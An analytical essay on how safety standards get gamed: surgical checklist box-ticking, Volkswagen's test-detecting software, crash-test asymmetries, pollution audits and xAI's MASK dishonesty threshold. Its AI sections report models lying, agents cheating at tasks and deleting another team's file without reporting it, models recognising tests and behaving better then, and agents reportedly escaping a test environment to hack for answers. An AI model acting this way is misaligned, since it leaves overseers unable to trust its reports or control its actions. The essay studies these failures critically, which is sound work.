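Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and Toronto to Manila and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. England's health service began a national programme within weeks.

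The study had no comparison group, so its results include the effect of anything else that changed in those months. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study. The improvement was similar with and without an observer in the room, but the teams without an observer also knew about the study, so this only partly rules out that explanation.

The hospitals also received a lot of help beyond the form. Each had a local investigator in charge, the support of its management, and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each investigator where the hospital's practice was weak, sent a training video, held a teleconference with the local team, and visited the hospital.

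At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist seems to have helped staff catch omissions there. At another, staff were already carrying out all six of the safety steps that the researchers measured for 94% of patients, and this figure did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings that the checklist added may have helped, or the improvement may have come from chance or from being studied. Haynes and colleagues could not tell, because they had no way to measure how often teams held these conversations.

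### What Ontario required and what happened

From July 2010, hospitals in Ontario had to report the share of operations in which they had used a surgical checklist, and the health ministry published each hospital's figure. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically determined whether a team had completed the checklist. The reported province-wide rate was 92% in the spring of 2010 and never fell below 98% after that June.

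In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared a three-month period before each of 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with a three-month period after, leaving out the three months on either side of the change. The earlier periods covered 109,341 operations and the later ones 106,370. The results below are adjusted for differences in the patients and their operations.

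| Outcome in Ontario | Before (95% confidence interval) | After (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% (0.66–0.76) | 0.65% (0.60–0.70) | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Complications within 30 days | 3.86% (3.76–3.96) | 3.82% (3.71–3.92) | 0.97 (0.90–1.03) |

A confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true values that fit the data well. Here that range runs from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise. The data therefore rule out a fall close to the halving in the eight-hospital study, but they do not show that the checklist had no effect. If the small fall in the death rate was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

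### Recorded and observed completion

Leape, who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, thought the likely reason for the result was that teams had not actually used the checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes him as saying that "gaming is universal" and that whoever is responsible for the documentation will make sure all the boxes are ticked. He also noted that 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had used a standard version unaltered, which he took to mean that their teams had never met to adapt it.

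Ticking a box is much quicker than pausing properly, which requires the whole team's attention and a surgeon willing to answer questions. Publishing compliance figures probably increased the temptation to tick the box without pausing, since a hospital that honestly reported 40% compliance would have looked like the most careless in the province.

Urbach's team did not observe operations, so Leape's explanation is an inference. Researchers who have observed operations elsewhere found large gaps between records and practice. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (2017) reports 86% completion according to medical records but 27% according to observers. Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose research group helped develop the checklist, writes in *When checklists work and when they don't* that hospitals in England reported almost universal adoption after a national mandate,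 but observers found that teams followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases.

In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues compared records of gynaecological operations with video. Surgical Safety Technologies, whose recording system they used, reports that the team held the first two pauses in all 45 operations and the third in 80%. But the quality of completion was 47% on video, compared with 89% in the records. An inspector who checked only whether the team had stopped would have missed most of this difference.

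Comparing patients whose teams finished the checklist with patients whose teams did not can exaggerate the checklist's effect, because a team may skip it when the patient is already in serious trouble. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations, and those patients were much less likely to die than the others. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the difference.

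### Training, time and an inflated first result

Ontario did not require formal team training. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 said they had used a special intervention or educational programme, but that could mean a single lecture or months of coaching. Gawande contrasts this with a programme at American veterans' hospitals, where the checklist came with a day of team training and deaths fell by 18% compared with other hospitals.

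He also thinks that Urbach's team measured too early and had too few patients at real risk. At the veterans' hospitals, deaths took three months to begin falling. About a fifth of the Ontario operations were on eyes, which patients almost never die from, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. These are fair objections to the claim that the checklist did nothing, but they offer much less support for the claim that it halves deaths, because Urbach's team found similar results over longer periods. Among patients who stayed in hospital, who were at much higher risk, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could also be due to chance.

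The original study may have overstated the checklist's benefit. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate in the medical journal BMJ against Haynes and Gawande, Urbach and Justin Dimick, another surgeon, pointed out that modern hospitals already required most of the steps on the list, and that nobody had shown any single step to reduce surgical deaths. The only published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Its analysis also left out patients whose teams had not followed the checklist. In the original eight-hospital study, the death rate at the four hospitals in richer countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but the change was not statistically significant.

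Low use of the checklist and an inflated first result could both help explain what happened in Ontario, and the reported compliance rates cannot separate them. Deaths fell by about 8.5%. If proper use of the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the eight hospitals, switching just under a fifth of operations to proper use would be expected to produce a fall of that size. If proper use cuts deaths by only 8.5%, switching every operation would be expected to produce the same fall. Hospitals could have reported 98% compliance either way. The ministry had found an easy way to count completed forms, but the count contained almost no information about whether people were making the checks or speaking up. Which explanation is right affects what to do next, because closer monitoring can close the gap between policy and practice but cannot make the checklist itself more effective.

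### Scotland and South Carolina

Scotland introduced the checklist over several years, starting in 2008. Each hospital had local champions, and the programme monitored progress and gave continuing support. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, summarises a study of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. The study found a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery. The death rate had been dropping by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, and dropped by 0.069 points a year during its introduction. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is unlikely to explain the fall. But the checklist was one part of a national safety programme, and the study cannot separate its effect from that of the other parts.

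South Carolina's programme was voluntary and offered hospitals coaching, team training and support from one another. In hospitals that completed it, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22%, with no such change in the state's other hospitals. Urbach and Dimick reply that deaths across the whole state did not fall, and that the hospitals that finished a demanding programme differ from the rest in many ways. Haynes and Gawande accept that teams able to improve are the likeliest to use the checklist well, but say that even these teams need a tool. (Gawande declared that he earns royalties from writing about checklists.)

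The evidence favours introducing the checklist with support over mandating it and relying on self-reported figures, but it is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from the checklist and how much from the support. Urbach and Dimick themselves want hospitals to keep using checklists because they improve teamwork and staff satisfaction.

### What a stronger standard would cost

Leape said that if he were in charge of a state's hospitals he would ask the legislature for $10 million to introduce this one practice properly. He had in mind a Michigan programme against bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. To join, a hospital had to form a team, agree to submit data and have its chief executive sign a letter of commitment. Training and preparation took five months. The programme included a checklist, but staff also stopped colleagues who were not following it, except in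 emergencies. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. Because the programme tracked infections, hospitals could not improve their results just by ticking boxes. Wrong-side operations are too rare for a single hospital to judge itself by them.

Direct observation is a cheaper improvement. Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, describe a hospital in Adelaide that raised checklist use from 3.5% to 63% over five rounds of changes. They acknowledge that observing operations takes more time and staff than auditing records, but a regulator would not need to observe many. If teams really complete the checklist in 27% of operations, as in the Australian study, a regulator who observed five randomly chosen operations would see it completed in all five only about once in 700 times. Teams will follow the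 checklist more closely while someone is watching, so the visits would still overstate the hospital's compliance, though probably by less than its own records do.

Requirements also use up health workers' goodwill. Urbach and Dimick describe workers as increasingly tired of new safety measures, many adopted without good evidence. Leape thinks safety projects should have been required from the start to reduce workload, and that most have increased it.

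### Software developers and the EU AI Act

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, found a similar impatience with paperwork among software developers at a startup that makes AI software for training and supporting people in industrial workplaces. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts extensive duties on "high-risk" systems. The startup's products were not high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare in case future ones were. In November 2025, eight employees (three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner) spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements drawn from the Act. They proposed ways to meet each requirement and charted the proposals by impact and effort.

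They rated requirements as high impact when these helped users or themselves, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, providing instructions, designing for human oversight, and logging what the system does. Logging took a lot of work, but the team already wanted it for finding faults, because customers often described errors incompletely and an engineer could use the logs to trace what had happened.

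Technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance ended up in the chart's high-effort, low-impact corner, labelled "Money Pit". The developers called the benefits of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible". They thought it would mainly serve auditors, and they would have to keep updating it as the product changed. They also did not know how much to write, because the simplified template promised to small companies under the Act was still missing eighteen months after enactment. They saw formal risk management as a rigid version of the testing and code review they already did.

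This is a small study of a favourable case. The company already held two management certifications, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer, so the participants discussed his work in front of him. The ratings also measure usefulness to developers, not safety. As Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos point out, outsiders who oversee a self-interested company need evidence, and a document that provides some may be worth having even if it doesn't help the people who write it.

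Still, the ratings suggest where box-ticking is likely. Seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time, and a team facing that tradeoff will probably put the least care into documents it sees as useless. Logging has an advantage over both the documentation and the ticked boxes on the surgical checklist, because the software produces the record as it runs and nobody has to vouch for it afterwards. Someone still has to read the logs, and the engineers at this company had their own reasons to do so.

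## Test scores: Volkswagen's diesels and xAI's honesty threshold

Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, so they could meet the standard by ticking a box. A performance standard instead measures a result, such as the emissions in a car's exhaust, which a manufacturer can't change by ticking a box. But a test covers only some of the conditions in which a product can do harm. If all learner drivers took their test on the same published route, instructors would teach the route, and examiners would learn less each year about who could drive. Similarly, when a safety test is narrow, fixed and known in advance, a manufacturer can make its product safe only under the test conditions, which usually costs less than making it safe everywhere.

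### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. When Volkswagen was selling "clean diesel" cars in the United States, the limit for such a car was 0.07 grams per mile. Regulators checked compliance in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published schedule of speeds with the car on rollers while instruments analysed the exhaust. The fixed schedule made sense because two cars' emissions are comparable only if the cars do the same work at the same temperature.

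But a car on rollers is easy to recognise. Its wheels turn while its steering wheel hardly moves, and its speed follows the test schedule almost second by second. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using software that detected the test from the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software, including about 482,000 two-litre diesels in the United States.

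Full emission control had drawbacks that customers would have noticed. One kind of system burns extra fuel and wears out the soot filter, and another needs refills of a urea solution. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that supervisors had concluded they could not design a diesel that met the new American limit and also attracted enough buyers. The demanding standard therefore contributed to the fraud, but it was not impossible to meet. A BMW X5, a larger and more expensive car, mostly met it on the road.

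The X5 was one of three diesels that a team at West Virginia University tested in 2013 for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit. The council expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The team fitted the cars with portable instruments, drove them around California, and took one of the two Volkswagens to Seattle and back. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the California air regulator's laboratory. The study reportedly cost about $50,000. After the team published it in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that did not fix the emissions. The company confessed only when regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

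Regulators had seen this trick before. In 1998, seven truck engine makers settled with the US government over software that switched engines to a dirtier setting on the highway. The case led West Virginia University to develop portable instruments to measure emissions, and regulators began to enforce limits for trucks on the road, but they kept relying on laboratory tests for cars.

The cost model suggests that Volkswagen made a bad bet. In 2012 the council estimated that a urea system for a small diesel cost the manufacturer roughly $400. For 482,000 cars that is about $193 million, a rough estimate of the saving because some of the cars already had part of the hardware. The main American settlement was worth up to $14.7 billion. With those figures, cheating pays only if the chance of detection is below about 1.3%. But Volkswagen's managers could not have known how large the bill would be.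 In the truck case, seven companies paid a total of $83.4 million in civil penalties, though they also had to spend far more on cleaner engines under the settlement.

### The side of the car that nobody tested

Carmakers can also fit a product to a test without breaking any rule. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, introduced a crash test for collisions that miss the car's main front structure. The driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The institute chose that side because every car has a driver but many have no passenger. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models in response, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. The institute later found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers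 of cars rated poor, which suggests that the changes saved lives.

In 2016 the institute crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side too. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4 than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. Several of the cars that did worse on the passenger's side looked symmetrical, so inspectors could not have relied on a visual check to find the problem.

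Engineers had a limited budget for weight and money, and the institute published a score for one side, so they spent more there, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor put all his effort into speed. This wasn't fraud, and passengers may have been no worse off than before the test existed. But a buyer who read "good" would reasonably have assumed the rating applied to both front seats.

### Testing on the road and on the other side

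A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet, and it did not publish the details. The European Union went further and made a road test part of approving new models from September 2017. During the test, the car carries portable instruments through towns and on country roads and motorways, in ordinary traffic.

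Europe needed the change more, because its problem went well beyond one dishonest company. In 2014 the council had found that 15 new diesels from several makers emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. The new rule at first allowed 2.1 times the limit, partly because portable instruments are less precise, and later about 1.5 times. Roadside sensors in European cities have since measured much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from the previous generation. Much of the cost fell on manufacturers, who had to add better exhaust treatment to cars that had been passing without it, which the council estimated at a few hundred dollars a car. The road test still covers only certain conditions, such as a range of temperatures and altitudes, and manufacturers have less reason to control emissions outside them.

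The IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made it a condition of its top award. Of the first 13 midsize cars, 10 earned a good rating, compared with one of seven SUVs the year before. These were different kinds of vehicle, and their makers knew the test was coming, so the figures exaggerate the rating's effect that year. The institute has not said what the extra strengthening cost. The same problem appeared in the back seat in 2022, when the institute added a dummy behind the driver to an older crash test and only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating.

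Each new crash test closes one gap in testing, and manufacturers know in advance which one. Testing a car in ordinary traffic closes many gaps at once, because nobody knows beforehand what combination of speed, hills and weather it will meet.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, adopted a test score as its standard for a danger that is much harder to measure than exhaust. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. The *Risk Management Framework* that xAI (2025) published on 20 August set one numerical condition for releasing a model in view of this danger: "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

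MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, is a public set of about 1,000 questions that test whether a model will say something it does not believe. In an invented example, a model is told to speak for a company that sells a diet pill, and a customer asks whether trials found that the pill works. In a separate conversation, without that pressure, the tester asks the model what the trials found. If the model tells the tester that the trials found no benefit but told the customer that they succeeded, it has lied. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, which introduces the test, describes its focus as situations where honesty is expected and matters, such as professional communication and the reporting of statistics.

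This is a reasonable test of honesty but a weak proxy for loss of control, which involves a model doing things nobody told it to do. A model that lies for the diet company is following its instructions. xAI's explanations of its scores support this reading. It has suggested that one model lied more partly because safety training had taught it to answer anything that was not clearly prohibited, and that another lied less because it had become better at following instructions. Honesty still has some connection to control, since supervisors depend on what a model reports about its own work, but the connection is weak. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from September 2025, goes further, saying that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning a model that pursues harmful aims of its own.

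A model could also improve its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent, because of how xAI calculates the rate. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) counts an answer as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them. Suppose a model gives consistent answers in the neutral conversation on 60% of the questions and lies on 80% of those. Its dishonesty rate is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, which is low enough to pass.

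A developer can also improve a score with little effort by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. xAI's framework lists a prompt telling its models not to deceive as one of its safeguards, and xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the same prompt it used in its products. This is a fair test of the product, but it gives outsiders less evidence about what the model would do when other instructions conflict with the prompt, as they might in the situations the standard is for.

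The threshold was so high that almost none of this was necessary. Grok 4, xAI's leading model when the framework appeared, had a dishonesty rate of 43%, so it passed without further work. A 5% limit would have blocked the release of every Grok model whose scores xAI published that year, and the company would more likely have dropped the limit than given up its business. A limit that started at 40% and fell each year would have required some effort but been possible to meet.

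### The model that failed

Six days after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%. The company wrote that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", because the model was meant for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It added that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks that could help someone build weapons or attack computers.

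The framework does not exempt coding models. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted, the threshold did not depend on what a model could do or what it was for. xAI also concedes in the card that people can use the model for general chat. Gallagher objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with coding agents, which run commands and change files, than with a chatbot.

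xAI could have made a better case. It ran MASK as a plain conversation, without the software through which a coding agent reads files and runs programs, so the 71.9% may reveal little about how the model behaves at work. But this is an argument for a different test of coding agents, and the card did not offer one for loss of control. The framework also had a clause under which the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risk that a benchmark had identified. The card did not invoke it. A standard with such a clause is hard to break at all, since the company that wants the release also weighs the benefits.

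The next models scored close to the threshold. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a product page, gives Grok 4 Fast a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. The page recommends switching on reasoning and adding honesty prompts. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 scored 49% in its "Thinking" version and 46% in the other. (Gallagher calls the 49% an honesty rate, but the model's card reports it as dishonesty.) These rates were higher than Grok 4's, although the card states that honesty training reduced how often the model lies. Both can be true if the rates would have been even higher without the training.

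With 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A model whose true rate was 51% would score below 50% about a quarter of the time. A company that tests several versions of a model near a threshold can therefore pass by releasing one that got a passing score by chance. Nothing suggests that xAI did this, but its framework did not require a safety margin or a count of attempts.

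Over the same period, Grok became much more likely to agree with users' mistakes. On a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, Grok 4 went along with it 7% of the time, while the two versions of Grok 4.1 did so 19% and 23% of the time. The framework listed this tendency, called sycophancy, alongside deception as something that could make loss of control more likely, but it set no limit for sycophancy.

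### A new test, and then no number

xAI (2025) kept the 50% limit when it rewrote the framework in December to comply with California's law on frontier AI. After that the test began to change. For Grok 4.20, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on "a modified version" of MASK, without describing the modification. In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) used "MASK-Rectified", which does not count an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role.

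| Model | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with and without reasoning | MASK | 47% and 63% |
| Grok 4.1, Thinking and Non-Thinking | MASK | 49% and 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

The correction is defensible, because playing a liar is not lying and the old grading may have confused the two. But the card gives no score for Grok 4.5 or 4.6 under the old rules, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 27% to about 1% comes from more honest models and how much from more lenient grading. Regulators who change an emissions test usually run some cars through both versions for this reason. xAI could do the same with a language model in very little time.

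By then xAI had removed the threshold. The version of its framework that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) mentions neither MASK nor any other numerical limit for loss of control. It refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without giving their values, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It also omits the earlier limit of one in 20 on answers to dangerous questions about biology and chemistry.

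The new document is better in some ways. It requires xAI to model how harm could occur, consider how reliable its tests are, carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year, and find the risks acceptable before any public release. These requirements are sensible, given how weak a proxy MASK is. However, outsiders could check the old threshold by comparing 71.9 with 50, and they can't see what xAI's overall judgment is based on. If a model as dishonest as Grok Code Fast 1 came out today, nobody outside the company could show that it broke the framework.

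### Cheating at ordinary work

An outside test that measures the danger more directly appeared on 1 December 2026. The security startup Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

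Nobody told the agent to do that, so the test bears more directly on control than MASK does. Cheating rates differ greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

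Grok 4.7 is a newer model than Grok 4.6, and cheating is not the same as lying under pressure, so the 50.9% does not contradict the 1.90% on xAI's card. But it shows that a good score on one test of behaviour may be a poor guide to results on another. A customer who saw only the card would have had no reason to expect a close relative of the model to cheat in about half its runs.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers cannot train on them directly, and it publishes results even for companies that don't want them published. It also sells AI security, which gives it an interest in showing that models are unsafe. Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of the work that agents do, and a shared storage problem is much less serious than a model resisting being shut down. The two may still be linked. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models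 that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect laboratory tests. A language model, however, may learn to detect tests without anybody intending it, because test questions tend to be tidier than real ones, use stock names for people, and offer implausibly convenient chances to misbehave. In the framework that set its threshold, xAI acknowledged that a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour "intentionally or unintentionally".

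Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges. Guessing would give 50%, and this was before the more capable models of 2026.

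Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had trained the model o3 not to break rules covertly, and the rate at which it did so in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested. Covert behaviour fell when the researchers increased this awareness in the reasoning and rose when they reduced it, so part of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

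Evidence from 2026 supports this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. In 9% of xAI's audits of Grok 4.20, the model said it was being tested, and xAI noted that this did not rule out awareness that the model did not express. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). InternetUA reports that a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that month and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers.

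Beyond some point, a stricter limit on misbehaviour selects for models that are better at spotting tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 20% of real tasks. It recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at its usual rate in the rest. Its measured rate is 0.1 × 20% = 2%, so it passes a limit of 5%. A limit of 1% would fail this model, but one that recognised 96% of tests would pass at 0.8% while misbehaving just as often in real tasks.

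This is worse than the Volkswagen case in one respect. Investigators eventually found the code that switched the emission controls, and the company had known about it all along. A trained model has no separate code for behaving well in tests, and its developer may believe the score.

The equivalent of a road test would be to measure behaviour in real use. xAI does some of this by monitoring Grok's public answers to people on the social network X. That covers chat, but coding agents work in private files that customers may not want anyone to see. Such monitoring also happens only after release. The delay is tolerable for car exhaust, because each car does a little harm each day and regulators can order a recall. But an AI model might do its worst damage once in a million tasks, and monitoring would record the disaster too late to prevent it. Before release, developers can give the new model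 real tasks that earlier models were given, which makes the test harder to recognise. They can also use the model inside the company under close watch, though this exposes staff to the risk first.

### What a number is still good for

These problems are reasons to distrust a passing score, but much weaker reasons to give up numerical thresholds, because a failing score is still informative. There is little to gain from making a model seem more dishonest than it is, so 71.9% was a real warning, even if MASK could not identify the problem.

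A numerical limit also lets outsiders notice a breach. The critics of Grok Code Fast 1 raised the problem within weeks, using only two of xAI's public documents. The West Virginia team could show that the Jetta's emissions were too high because the law set a limit of 0.07 grams. If the law had required cars to be "as clean as reasonably practicable", Volkswagen's lawyers could have argued about the meaning for years. Many AI companies' frameworks are closer to that wording, with terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition.

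The drawback is that visible breaches are embarrassing, and a company that writes its own standard can avoid them by dropping the number. xAI has not explained why it dropped its limit, and it may have decided that MASK was a poor test. It could have kept a numerical limit and improved the test. For example, it could have promised not to release an agent that cheats in more than 5% of runs on questions that an outside group writes, keeps secret and replaces regularly. On Gray Swan's figures, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models would meet that limit today. Grok 4.7's rate would be ten times the limit, so xAI would have to improve its model substantially or delay a release.

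Such a promise would still need someone able to act on a failure. xAI published a score well over its own limit and released the model anyway, whereas Volkswagen confessed when regulators were about to refuse to approve the next year's cars.

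## Audits: polluting factories in Gujarat, hiring software in New York and frontier AI

Volkswagen had neither chosen nor paid the nonprofit researchers who exposed its cars. An audit is an outsider's check on whether an organisation meets a standard, but in nearly every industry the organisation hires its own auditor. A company with something to hide can look for an auditor who won't find it, which may cost much less than fixing the problem.

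### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, in western India, has about 5% of the country's people, 19% of its manufacturing output and three of its five most polluted rivers. Government inspections were weak, so in 1996 the state's High Court made the factories most likely to pollute submit an audit every year. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and sends the readings to the state's pollution control board.

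Several rules were meant to keep the auditors honest. Each team needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the bill. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board distrusted the reports and hardly looked at them. The factories sued to abolish the scheme, arguing that the board did not follow up the audits, but they lost.

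In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the board's cooperation in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was the 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. They randomly assigned 233 to the new arrangement, and the other 240 carried on as before.

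Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

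A 20% chance of a repeat visit is a stronger deterrent than it sounds because the risk accumulates across plants. An auditor who invented readings at ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, would avoid them all only about 11% of the time.

### What the repeat measurements found

The same colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old arrangement. The results for airborne dust were the most striking. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit. If plants had been controlling their emissions just tightly enough to pass, the repeat readings would have clustered in the same range, so the auditors must have been making numbers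 up. They seem to have recorded a narrow pass even for some very clean plants, presumably because measuring costs money and a narrow pass attracts little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new one. This is unusually clear evidence of structural risk. The false reports came mainly from the way the plants hired their auditors, so reporting could become honest without finding more honest firms.

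The plants with the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, Duflo and colleagues found that emissions at these plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation describes how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, from an average of 191. The legal limit was 30, so it is not surprising that the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

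Nearly all the improvement was at the dirtiest plants, because those were the ones the board was most likely to punish. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened it with closure or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. For plants less than one and a half times over, it did so in under 10%. Honest audits worked by exposing plants to these penalties, and would presumably have achieved less under a regulator that never punished anyone. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old arrangement contribute a lot to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

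The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered because they were tested together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Auditors could take higher pay and still misreport if nobody checked their readings. Repeat measurements would be a weak incentive if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, their fee would not cover the cost of measuring anything.

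Paying auditors for accuracy may have helped. When it began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants with the new arrangement, with no similar jump at the others. But something else might have changed then, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. A government that copied only the cheapest of the four changes could not count on the same improvement.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the whole reform at about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and its benefits at about $7,300. They warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

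### What New York's bias audit calculates

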